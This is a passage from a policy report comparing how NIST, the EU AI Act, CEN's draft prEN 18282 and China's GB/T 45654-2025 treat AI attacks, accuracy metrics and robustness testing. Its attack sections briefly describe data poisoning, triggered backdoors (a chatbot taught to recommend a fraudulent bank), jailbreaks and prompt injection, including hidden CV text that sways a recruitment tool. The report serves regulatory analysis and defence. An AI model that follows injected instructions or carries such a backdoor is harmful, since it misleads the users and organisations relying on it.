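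The draft may also be narrower than the Commission requested. According to StandICT.eu's *Cybersecurity for AI Systems*, the request for standards also covered attacks that exploit a system's digital assets or the underlying IT infrastructure. CEN leaves conventional infrastructure to other cybersecurity standards, so a provider could follow all of Clause 10 and still have its model stolen through a server breach.

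Some of CEN's definitions go beyond the Act. Its definition of a confidentiality attack, for example, includes extracting training data, model parameters and system prompts, which are the operator's standing instructions to a chatbot. NIST covers largely the same attacks under the term "privacy".

The frameworks define data poisoning differently. The Act applies the term to attacks on the training data set, while CEN also includes attacks on data that a finished system retrieves while answering. If someone plants a false document among the company documents that a chatbot looks up, CEN's definition counts this as data poisoning. NIST discusses the same attack as a technique of indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls a resource and doesn't alter the training data. Two laboratories using different frameworks could therefore classify the same test differently.

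Clause 10.6, on threats related to generative AI models, is not part of the grid and has no headings for the five verbs. It can't be much longer than a page, because Clause 11 starts one page later. CEN defines direct and indirect prompt injection in terms close to NIST's, and Clause 10.6 is the natural place for measures against them. If the measures are there, prompt injection, the attack most characteristic of chatbots, would get less space than any of the five threats in the Act.

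### What the Chinese standard names

GB/T 45654-2025 has no taxonomy of attacks. In CSET's translation, Clause 5.3 requires providers to monitor inputs continuously to prevent "malicious input attacks, such as injection attacks, data theft, and adversarial attacks". Clause 5.1 requires them to inspect the model regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning the model or making it unlearn the harmful behaviour. The seven definitions in Clause 3 cover none of these attacks.

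The attack terms are not defined, so "injection attacks" could mean either prompt injection or the much older technique of inserting commands into a database query. Prompt injection is more likely, since the clause is about input to the model. "Data theft" is listed as an attack through the input, so it probably means getting the chatbot to reveal data rather than breaking into a server. A separate requirement to keep the training environment apart from the one that serves users deals with leaks and improper access.

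The framework does not name poisoning, although a backdoor is one of its possible results. Providers must filter all training data for illegal and unhealthy content, such as extremism or pornography. That filter would miss ordinary-looking web pages that an attacker could plant to teach a chatbot to recommend a fraudulent bank whenever a certain phrase appears. The backdoor inspection would have to catch the problem, and it might not count as a backdoor if the chatbot recommended the bank to everyone, with or without the phrase.

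Under the methods in Appendix B, assessors check that the provider has a technical solution for finding backdoors, a way of detecting malicious inputs, and records or logs for both. They can do this without agreeing on what an adversarial attack is, which may be why TC260 did not define the term.

### The lists side by side

In the table below, a short explanation in Article 15(5) counts as a definition, as does the same explanation where CEN repeats it. The prEN 18282 column covers the public part of the draft.

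| Attack or weakness | NIST AI 100-2e2025 | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Named and defined | Named and defined | Named and defined | Absent |
| Model poisoning | Named and defined | Named and defined | Named and defined | Absent |
| Backdoors | Named and defined | Absent | Absent | Named only |
| Evasion, adversarial examples | Named and defined | Named and defined | Named and defined | Named only, as "adversarial attacks" |
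| Theft of data or model details | Named and defined, as privacy compromise | Named only, as confidentiality attacks | Named and defined | Named only, as "data theft" |
| Direct prompt injection | Named and defined | Absent | Named and defined | Named only, as "injection attacks" |
| Indirect prompt injection | Named and defined | Absent | Named and defined | Named only, if "injection attacks" includes it |
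| Getting around restrictions on use | Named and defined, as misuse enablement | Absent | Absent | Absent as an attack; covered by content rules |
| Attacks on availability | Named and defined | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Model flaws | Absent | Named only | Named only | Absent |

Only evasion and theft of information appear in all four columns. An attack marked "absent" may still be prohibited or covered by another provision. For example, an attack that severely slows the X-ray classifier alters its performance, so the general duty in Article 15(5) applies. China's requirement for backups and recovery plans would help with the consequences of such a slowdown, whatever caused it.

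The American and European lists are similar. Every attack named in the Act has a counterpart in NIST's taxonomy, and CEN's additions on prompt injection bring the two closer. The Chinese list is harder to compare. "Adversarial attacks" may mean the same thing in China as in the US, but nothing in GB/T 45654-2025 requires a provider or an assessor to interpret it that way.

### Whether a user can be an attacker

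NIST treats the main user of a system as a possible attacker. Someone who talks a chatbot out of its restrictions to obtain harmful text is carrying out a direct prompting attack, and the goal is misuse. NIST counts this as an attack only if there is a restriction to get around, so getting the same text from a chatbot that gives it to anyone who asks is not an attack, though the chatbot may be dangerous.

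Article 15(5) instead concerns "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits some attackers better than others. If a tool uses a language model to screen job applications, an applicant might hide text in a CV to influence the ranking. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* lists this alongside adversarial examples, and the applicant is fairly clearly a third party with no authority to instruct the tool. A recruiter who is authorised to use the tool might also type instructions to make it favour young applicants despite a built-in block. NIST treats this as a direct prompting attack like any other, but the Act's wording leaves it unclear whether the recruiter counts as an unauthorised third party, as with the radiographer who falsifies scans.

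Two arguments support including the recruiter anyway. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks, attempts to bypass a model's safety restrictions, closer to the Act's cybersecurity requirement than to its robustness requirement because they exploit vulnerabilities. CEN's definition of direct prompt injection requires only "an attacker" who gives the system instructions contrary to its intended use, and the note beneath it refers to input from users. However, CEN's introduction repeats the phrase about unauthorised third parties in stating the whole draft's aim. It also tells providers to take foreseeable misuse into account, which could cover the recruiter without making him an attacker.

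The Act has a separate rule for foreseeable misuse. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that providers of high-risk systems must assess risks from uses outside the intended purpose that people can reasonably be expected to try. The Act's most demanding rules against misuse apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A provider that reads Article 15(5) narrowly would still have to consider the recruiter in its risk assessment, but could argue that the cybersecurity requirement doesn't oblige it to test the tool's resistance to him.

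TC260 deals with harmful prompts mainly through rules on content. The chatbot has to refuse questions that obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, and the provider has to publish rules for suspending users who keep entering such information. Suspension therefore depends on what users type, not on whether they defeat a safeguard. A prompt that gets past the safeguards might also count as an "injection attack" under Clause 5.3, but the standard doesn't make this clear.

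The difference would affect any count of incidents. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 harmful answers in a month, 10 to users who worked around its restrictions and 40 to people who asked ordinary questions. NIST's taxonomy covers the 10. The Chinese list of content risks covers all 50 because it concerns the text, not how the user obtained it. If Article 15(5) applied to the chatbot, it would cover between zero and 10, depending on who counts as an unauthorised third party.

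### What counts as a small change

CEN defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. NIST's glossary and Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act don't limit the size of the perturbation. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes the model misclassify or misbehave, and the Act defines it as an input designed to cause a mistake.

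Even for images, "small" means little without a measure. Suppose an X-ray has a million pixels. One attacker changes every pixel by 2 brightness steps, and another changes a single pixel by 200. NIST mentions three common ways to measure such changes, and they disagree about which is smaller:

| Measure | Every pixel changed by 2 | One pixel changed by 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed ($\ell_0$) | 1,000,000 | 1 |
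| Overall size, as in the formula above ($\ell_2$) | 2,000 | 200 |
| Largest change to any pixel ($\ell_\infty$) | 2 | 200 |

Real attackers do not necessarily keep their changes small. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing websites. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web page images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple image edits instead of calculating the smallest change that would work. The ID.me face recognition service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Many of these involved pictures of other people or disguises such as masks, which are not small changes to a face.

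Prompts fit the definition even less well. People ask a public chatbot about everything, so it has no "typical or expected input" from which to measure a distance. Text also changes by whole characters or words, so it can't be altered as slightly as the brightness of a pixel can. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on chatbots in which the altered prompt looks quite different from the original but means exactly the same, and they put the distance in meaning at zero.

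The language of perturbations can still work for some prompt injections. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) models injection into an agent's memory as

$$M_t' = \mathrm{inject}(M_t, \delta)$$

where $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$, $\delta$ is the text the attacker adds and $M_t'$ is the poisoned memory. The framework calls $\delta$ "bounded", so there is a limit to what the attacker can add. This suits indirect injection, where a web page or stored note existed before the attacker touched it and a tester can compare the two versions. In direct injection, the attacker may write the whole prompt, and there is no original to compare it with. A bound isn't the same as smallness, either. An attacker with a limit of 500 words could rewrite a short note completely.

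The word "small" is unlikely to exclude many attacks from prEN 18282. CEN separately defines "model evasion" as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. A disguised face would count as evasion even if it is not an adversarial example, and Clause 10.3 covers both. The definition is so broad that prompt injection could also count as model evasion, which would bring it under the five headings of Clause 10.3 as well as the single page of Clause 10.6. A provider that relied on the phrase "small perturbation" would probably miss this and prepare its chatbot for much less than the draft may require.

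## What each framework requires on accuracy

Accuracy requirements address mistakes that AI systems make without an attacker's involvement. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare it. NIST gives voluntary advice on how to measure and report accuracy. GB/T 45654-2025 requires Chinese providers to take measures to improve accuracy but sets no error rate.

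### The duty to reach a level and declare it

Under the first paragraph of Article 15, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The X-ray classifier must therefore remain accurate after the hospital buys new scanners, but the Act doesn't specify whether 95% accuracy is enough. Under the second paragraph, the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The third requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, which go to the hospital or other organisation that uses the system.

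Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires providers to name their accuracy metrics in the technical documentation, justify them for the particular system, and give the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* by Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026). They found no adopted standard, official guideline or court decision that clarifies what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means, and could not establish whether anyone was developing the benchmarks the Act calls for.

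A provider that builds on another company's language model may struggle to fill in this documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how hard it is for such providers to get technical information from the model's developer. Providers can still measure how well their recruitment tool ranks applicants, but they may not know whether their test cases were in the model's training data, which would inflate the score.

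### A screening example

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 people for a condition that 100 of them have. It finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 300 healthy people.

| | Has the condition | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,600 |

Three common metrics give very different impressions of this result:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{80 + 9{,}600}{10{,}000} = 96.8\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{80}{380} \approx 21\%$$

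Recall is the share of real cases the system finds, and precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. A second system that flags nobody would be useless, but it would have higher accuracy because 99% of the people are healthy.

| Metric | Screening system | System that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 99% |
| Recall | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | 21% | Undefined |
| Balanced accuracy (average of the success rates on sick and healthy people) | 88.5% | 50% |
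| F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) | 33% | 0% |

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a real example, a skin cancer app whose makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program always answering "no melanoma" could score about as well across the general population.

A provider could probably meet the wording of Article 15(3) by declaring any of the screening system's five scores, as long as it named the metric. The provider must also justify the metric in the technical documentation, which is a stronger safeguard, but the hospital reading the instructions may not see that justification.

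### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) defines "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one possible metric. The system that flags nobody would fail under this definition despite its 99% statistical accuracy.

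The standard must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate" their accuracy metrics and levels, taking into account risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where justified, it must also establish metrics for measuring the accuracy of certain kinds of system "against suitably defined levels". That phrase allows the drafters to set numbers for particular uses but doesn't require them to.

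The Commission's request calls for robustness and cybersecurity standards that cover every element of Article 15, paragraphs 4 and 5, but it ties the accuracy standard to paragraph 3, the duty to declare accuracy levels. A standard that dealt only with declarations would not satisfy the request, because the Commission also asks for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy.

The request expires on 28 February 2027. JTC 21 cannot realistically finish the accuracy standard by then, so the Commission will probably need to extend or replace the request.

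### Four choices behind an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score to accept. Each choice involves a judgement about which harms are tolerable, even when the choice looks purely technical.

Plain accuracy, for example, treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. In melanoma screening, a false alarm causes anxiety and an unnecessary examination, while a missed case can leave a cancer untreated. A developer could instead count each missed case as equal to $U$ false alarms. The screening system's errors would then cost $300 + 20U$, and those of the system that flags nobody would cost $100U$. The screening system is better when

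$$300 + 20U < 100U, \quad \text{that is, when } U > 3.75$$

Anyone who thinks a missed case is at least four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer it. But $U$ cannot be determined from the test data. Using any value for $U$ also assumes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out is ethically controversial.

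Combined scores can hide these judgements. The F1 score gives precision and recall equal weight, and a more general version uses a parameter, $\beta$, to favour one over the other. The effect of $\beta$ isn't linear, so an auditor would struggle to infer the developer's priorities from the score. Reporting each metric separately is clearer, but someone must then decide what score is acceptable on each.

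Annex IV already requires separate figures for relevant groups of people. Suppose 10 of the 100 people with the condition are under 30, and the screening system finds only 4 of them but 76 of the other 90. Its overall recall is still 80%, but its recall for people under 30 is 40%.

The choice of test population can change the figures as much as the choice of metric. Suppose the developers test the same system on 10,000 patients at a specialist clinic, where half have the condition. If it finds cases and raises false alarms at the same rates as before, its precision rises from 21% to 96%, while its accuracy falls from 96.8% to 88.5%. A hospital therefore learns little from a declared figure unless the provider also describes the people in the test.

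Developers often try to make a test set representative by keeping the proportions of characteristics such as sex or diagnosis the same as in the full data. This is difficult with several characteristics at once, because a test set can have the right proportions of women and of black patients but too few black women to reveal a problem. When the data include several photographs of each patient, it may also be better to keep all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set, because the developer wants to know how the system will perform on new patients.

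Even a large test can leave the most important figure uncertain. Only 100 of the 10,000 people in the screening example have the condition, so the 95% confidence interval for recall is 80% plus or minus about eight percentage points. The interval for accuracy, which is calculated from all 10,000 people, is only plus or minus about a third of a point.

The acceptable score depends on what the system is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while a less accurate one may be good enough to support general practitioners. Someone must still decide whether to compare the system with the average dermatologist or the best one.

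They expect the harmonised standard to prescribe a procedure and leave these choices to providers, and ultimately to enforcement agencies. European standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements, and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. This prediction seems likely, but the draft's requirements are confidential. JTC 21 could also settle some of the choices without setting a pass mark, for instance by requiring every provider of a screening system to declare recall and precision separately.

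### Standards for particular tasks

More specialised standards could narrow the choices further. ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, defines methods for assessing how well machine learning systems classify, which is what the screening system does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite it as one of the international standards that focus on procedure and give little advice on acceptable performance. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, on software testing, calls for testers to justify their metrics in terms of the model's risks, much as Annex IV does.

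ISO/IEC 23282 covers systems that process natural language. According to ETUC, it explains how to select, carry out and interpret evaluations, and sets requirements for implementing the metrics and for the technical resources that testers use. It also covers non-numerical methods, which could help with open-ended tasks like the chatbot's letter to a landlord. Members had approved the draft with comments by February 2026.

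CEN published a draft of prEN 18281, on computer vision, in March 2026. A catalogue summary of the draft emphasizes metrics that fit the intended application, such as accuracy and fairness for face recognition, or fidelity and realism for generated images. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe the language and vision documents as technical reports, but prEN 18281 is labelled a draft European standard on its cover, so it can contain requirements that a company must meet if it claims to follow the standard.

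Both documents are further along than Part 4, the general accuracy standard. They could help two laboratories calculate the same score for the same X-ray classifier, but they are less likely to specify how many missed pneumonias a hospital should accept.

ETUC reports that ISO and IEC members had until 29 April 2026 to vote on a new project, ISO/IEC 26582, which would set requirements for assessing an AI system's "functional correctness". This term is close to what the Commission means by accuracy.

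### NIST's advice on measurement

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework makes "valid and reliable" the base for all other characteristics of a trustworthy system. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, which is close to the Commission's idea of accuracy. The framework advises developers to pair accuracy figures with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and to consider false positive and false negative rates. It also suggests breaking results down by data segment. A company that followed this advice for the screening system would already have much of what Annex IV requires.

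NIST's newer guidance is mostly about language models. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers), running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) says evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should also record whether the benchmark measures this directly or is only a proxy. They should take particular care when giving the model internet access, because it might look up the answers. Reports should include confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested. The comment period on the draft ended on 31 March, and NAAIMES (2026),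 an international network for AI measurement, still cited the draft in July.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's *New Report*, which announced it in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often confuse the two, and buyers usually want to know the generalized accuracy.

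Suppose an evaluator asks a chatbot $n$ questions, $k$ times each. Let $W$ be the average variance between its answers to the same question, and $B$ the variance in its success rate between questions. The squared standard errors are then

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{W}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nk}$$

Asking each question more times reduces only the terms with $W$, so the evaluator needs more questions to reduce $B/n$. If an evaluator asks 200 questions ten times each, and $W = 0.04$ and $B = 0.12$, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points as a measure of benchmark accuracy. As a measure of generalized accuracy, its margin is about 4.9 points. Another chatbot that scored 83% with similar margins would be better at those 200 questions, but might not be better at others like them.

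NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases the technique gave narrower confidence intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also revealed differences between benchmarks on which models had similar average scores. For example, one set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid. Their results varied more between table problems than between logic problems, but varied less across repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same logic problem.

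This kind of consistency matters for reliability, which the draft neglects, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Suppose one model always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100, and another has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Both have 70% accuracy, but if they attempt every task five times, the first will succeed all five times on 70 tasks and the second on only about 17. A company could give the first model's 30 failures to human staff, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

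The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models released since then may be more consistent. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

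NIST leaves organisations to decide what they need from a system. Its August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives them a four-stage method for designing their own assessments of language models and older kinds of machine learning. NAAIMES's guidance likewise doesn't cover how to interpret results. But NIST offers some shared tests through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, where developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data. The first tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks of this kind.

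### China's requirement to take measures

Clause 5.2 of GB/T 45654-2025 requires technical measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of generated content, as the standard uses those terms. Under the reference methods in CSET's translation, assessors check that the provider's internal rules include requirements for both and that its technical plans include measures to improve them. This check doesn't require assessors to ask the chatbot any factual questions, so the result depends on the provider's documents rather than the chatbot's error rate. The same clause sets a minimum "qualified rate", but this measures risky content, not accuracy.

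European providers will also rely heavily on documents, since most can assess their own systems, but their documents have to contain accuracy figures. The Chinese standard requires providers to tell users about "limitations of the service", which could include a tendency to make mistakes, but providers don't have to say how often mistakes happen.

TC260 is more specific about the accuracy of training data. When people label data to teach a model a task, the provider must manually check a sample from every batch and have the whole batch labelled again if the sample contains inaccurate content. The standard doesn't set the sample size. If 2% of the labels in a batch are wrong, a random sample of 10 has an 82% chance of containing none of the errors, while a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. For data that teach a model to give safe answers, a reviewer must approve every item.

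Other Chinese standards may well set accuracy metrics. The title of GB/T 45288.2-2025, the second part of China's series on large models, includes "evaluation metrics and methods". The lack of an error rate in GB/T 45654-2025 is therefore evidence about TC260's safety requirements, not Chinese AI standards as a whole.

GB/T 45654-2025 counts some inaccurate answers as safety risks. For all services, its list of 31 risks includes "false and harmful information". The list also has an extra category for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information, psychological counselling, financial information, automatic control and critical infrastructure. The two risks in this category are content that is "grossly inconsistent" with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, and content that has no gross errors but cannot help the user. Providers of these services also need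 protective measures that suit the level of risk, and assessors look for these measures in the technical plans.

The word "grossly" may exclude some harmful errors. If a medical chatbot claimed that antibiotics cure viral infections, that would clearly count as a gross error. If it told a patient to take a medicine every four hours instead of every six, an assessor might not call the error gross, although the patient could come to harm. Even gross errors may have little effect on the qualified rate, because the recommended bank of at least 2,000 test questions needs only 20 on each of these two risks.

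## Robustness to faults, unfamiliar inputs and changing conditions

A declared accuracy figure describes how a system performs under test conditions. Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers changes in those conditions that are not meant to cause harm, such as when a server fails, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a system starts to learn from its own incorrect outputs.

### What Article 15(4) requires

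The duty to be "as resilient as possible" covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in both the system and its surroundings, particularly those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. For example, a radiographer might enter a child's X-ray under an adult's name, or the hospital's records software might start sending images in a new format. Providers must take technical and organisational measures against such problems.

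Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, which probably limits the requirement to be "as resilient as possible". Taken literally, the second phrase would require a provider to keep improving resilience indefinitely, since it could always add another server. The Act doesn't explain how the two phrases relate.

The Act then suggests, but doesn't require, technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. AESIA gives the example of an AI system that helps the police spot false crime reports. Copies run in data centres in different places, so a failure in one doesn't interrupt the service. If two centres are each down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down at once 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

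However, both centres run the same model, so a report written in unfamiliar slang will cause the same error in both copies. Unfamiliar inputs need a different backup, such as a police officer who reads the report.

Recital 75 describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system stop safely when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. AESIA suggests alerting staff first and shutting the system down automatically if nobody responds within a safe time. A system can also keep running when some information is missing. In AESIA's example, a tool that evaluates employees for promotion alerts staff to employees with less information than average. It also offers an alternative list in which it estimates the missing information from colleagues with complete files. This keeps the tool available, but an employee could lose a promotion because of other people's records, so the alert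 is probably the more important safeguard.

Under the last part of the paragraph, if a system continues to learn after it reaches the market, its provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if the X-ray classifier misses 50 of 1,000 pneumonia cases, the hospital files those X-rays as healthy, and the classifier then learns from the files, it will treat its own mistakes as correct answers and may miss more similar cases next year.

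Nolte and colleagues describe such feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. Their example is a film recommender whose suggestions gradually change its viewers' tastes. This can happen even if the recommender never learns anything new. In that case, the Act's rule on feedback loops would not apply, although the general duty at the start of paragraph 4 might.

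AESIA advises providers to apply the rule also to systems they retrain through updates. This seems sensible, since a classifier retrained yearly on hospital files develops the same problem, only more slowly. In AESIA's police example, officers record the truth about reports the system got wrong, and later versions learn from these corrections.

### What the Commission expects from the standard

The European Commission's standardisation request calls for standards to cover all of Article 15(4). Part 5 of prEN 18229 therefore has to address redundancy and feedback loops, and a method for measuring drops in accuracy would not be enough on its own.

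The request's general rules require every standard to include, where applicable, testing procedures, objectively verifiable criteria and methods that providers can implement. Each standard must also offer at least a range of technical options so that providers can choose one that suits their system's purpose. The standards must take account of the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. This definition could keep some of the more ambitious ways of proving robustness out of the mandatory clauses.

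### Three ways to assess a neural network

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, the overview that CEN-CENELEC republished, distinguishes empirical, formal and statistical methods, according to Tamponi and colleagues.

Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement. For instance, radiologists might use the classifier in a second hospital for a month and judge whether its mistakes are tolerable.

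Formal methods use mathematical proof. They are the subject of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). A typical property to prove is stability, which means that the output stays the same for every input close to a given one:

$$f(x) = f(x_0) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_0$ is the given input, and $\varepsilon$ again limits the change to any single value.

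Suppose a very simple classifier takes only two values, the cloudiness of the left lung, $a$, and of the right lung, $b$, each on a scale from 0 to 100. It calculates

$$s = 0.6a + 0.4b - 50$$

and reports pneumonia if $s$ is above zero. For an X-ray with $a = 60$ and $b = 55$, the score is 8. If each value can change by up to 5, the lowest possible score comes from $a = 55$ and $b = 50$:

$$0.6 \times 55 + 0.4 \times 50 - 50 = 3$$

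This is still above zero, so the classifier will report pneumonia for every input within that distance. Testing inputs one by one could not show this, because there are infinitely many of them.

But the proof doesn't show that the diagnosis is correct. If the cloudiness comes from an old scar, the classifier is wrong about this patient, and the proof guarantees that it will give the same wrong diagnosis for every similar image.

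The result also applies only to this X-ray, and AESIA points out that all local proofs have this limit. Another X-ray with $a = 52$ and $b = 51$ has a score of 1.6, and lowering both values by 2 changes the diagnosis. The proof does not cover larger changes either. If the second hospital's scanner lowers both values by 10, the first X-ray's score falls to −2 and the classifier misses the pneumonia.

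Real networks are too complicated for this calculation, so proof tools often estimate a lower limit for the score. If the true minimum is 3 but the tool can only show that it is above −1, the proof fails even though the classifier is stable. A proof about a model also doesn't cover the scanner, the server or the radiologist. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act regulates whole systems, while machine learning research often deals with models alone.

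Statistical methods measure how a network performs on a sample of altered or unfamiliar data. If a tester randomly alters 1,000 copies of an X-ray and the network's diagnosis never changes, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such alterations would change it. This evidence is weaker than a proof, but testers can use statistical methods for conditions that are hard to put into a formula, such as the way another hospital's images differ.

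### How the draft statistical standard works

The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 sets out a procedure for these statistical tests. The organisation first describes the inputs the system should handle (its intended domain) and the disturbances it should withstand. It must set a threshold before the assessment. It can then compare performance under normal and unusual conditions, or count how often a particular change causes a failure. To test a text classifier, for example, the tester might swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and see whether the output changes.

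The draft distinguishes unusual conditions inside the domain from conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. A different mix of familiar inputs can also count as a change in conditions. If the recogniser correctly recognises 96% of sentences spoken by women and 90% of those spoken by men, its overall accuracy is 93% with equal numbers of each. In a workplace where 80% of the speakers are men, overall accuracy falls to 91.2%, even though accuracy for each group is unchanged.

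Testers must assess disturbances separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A classifier might classify dark images and blurred images correctly but fail on images that are both dark and blurred.

An organisation can also achieve robustness by handing difficult cases to a person. The test then measures how well the system recognises those cases. If the X-ray classifier flags 90 of 100 unusually dark images for a radiologist, the concern is the 10 it classifies without review.

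The draft requires the organisation to keep testing after launch. It must regularly collect representative data and test the system against the original thresholds, more often for riskier uses. If a network keeps learning, the organisation must test it on both its new data and its earlier data. This would reveal a classifier that could no longer read images from an older scanner. The tests could still miss a feedback loop, because if the labels in the new data came from the classifier's own outputs, its mistakes would count as correct.

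ISO/IEC registered Part 3 as a draft international standard on 2 December 2025. Voting on the draft has closed, but ISO/IEC still lists the standard as under development.

A separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25864, *Resilience Assessment of AI Systems*, will cover resilience in AI systems generally. It went to a ballot for new projects on 19 November 2025, and DIN's *Resilience assessment of AI systems* lists it as an approved project that began on 17 February 2026. The specification's planned scope includes "quantifiable metrics", which could help a hospital, for instance, compare how quickly two systems recover from the same failure.

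### Whether one general standard can be enough

Tamponi and colleagues find that the Act's robustness rules lack parameters, metrics and acceptable limits. They doubt that general standards will supply them, because the right test depends on the use, the data and the type of model. A self-driving car needs protection against deliberate attacks, for example, but this may matter much less for an epidemiologist's forecasting model.

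Two studies tested similar neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a network for detecting kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a network to recognise signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from Shenzhen, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies used AUROC, which measures how well a system ranks diseased cases above healthy ones. But the first measured resistance to attack and the second measured performance on images from a different source, so a good result on one test wouldn't imply a good result on the other.

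The comparison shows that researchers choose different tests for similar systems, but a hospital could reasonably want both tests for both systems. Tissue slides also vary between laboratories, and someone could tamper with a chest X-ray.

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping a general standard for shared principles and terms, with more specific standards for each field beneath it. The specific standards would list the likely disturbances at each stage of a system's life, with their causes and possible remedies. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of good practices, where providers could suggest new methods and share their experience. It would recommend suitable benchmarks, as well as sandboxes, where national authorities supervise tests under realistic conditions. Benchmarks can become obsolete within months, and a repository would be easier to update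 than a standard.

They argue that the Commission's request already calls for this sensitivity to context. The 2025 version only partly supports this. It requires a range of technical options, but it allows standards for particular sectors without requiring them, and its specific requirements for such standards concern human oversight and accuracy, not robustness.

The proposal would also add work for organisations that have not yet finished the general standard, and following the repository's advice would not bring a presumption of conformity. An agreed list of disturbances for chest X-rays would still help, because providers could no longer test only in conditions where their classifier does well.

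### Seven checks for Article 15

While the standards are unfinished, an assessor still needs something to check. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, link each of the Act's main requirements to practical checks. They divide these into tests of how a system behaves and controls, such as safeguards and documentation. For Article 15, they list seven:

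| Check | What the assessor looks for | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Trials with extreme loads or unusual cases | Test |
| Drift detection | A way to notice changes in the incoming data | Test |
| Chaos engineering | Trials in which engineers cause faults in a realistic environment | Test |
| Fail-over architecture | Spare components that take over after a failure | Control |
| Red teaming | Trials that imitate an attacker | Test |
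| Human fallback | A way to transfer control to a person | Control |
| Model calibration | Confidence scores that match actual performance | Test |

Calibration is useful when conditions change. If the X-ray classifier assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 diagnoses but only 920 are correct, it is overconfident, and radiologists may trust it too much.

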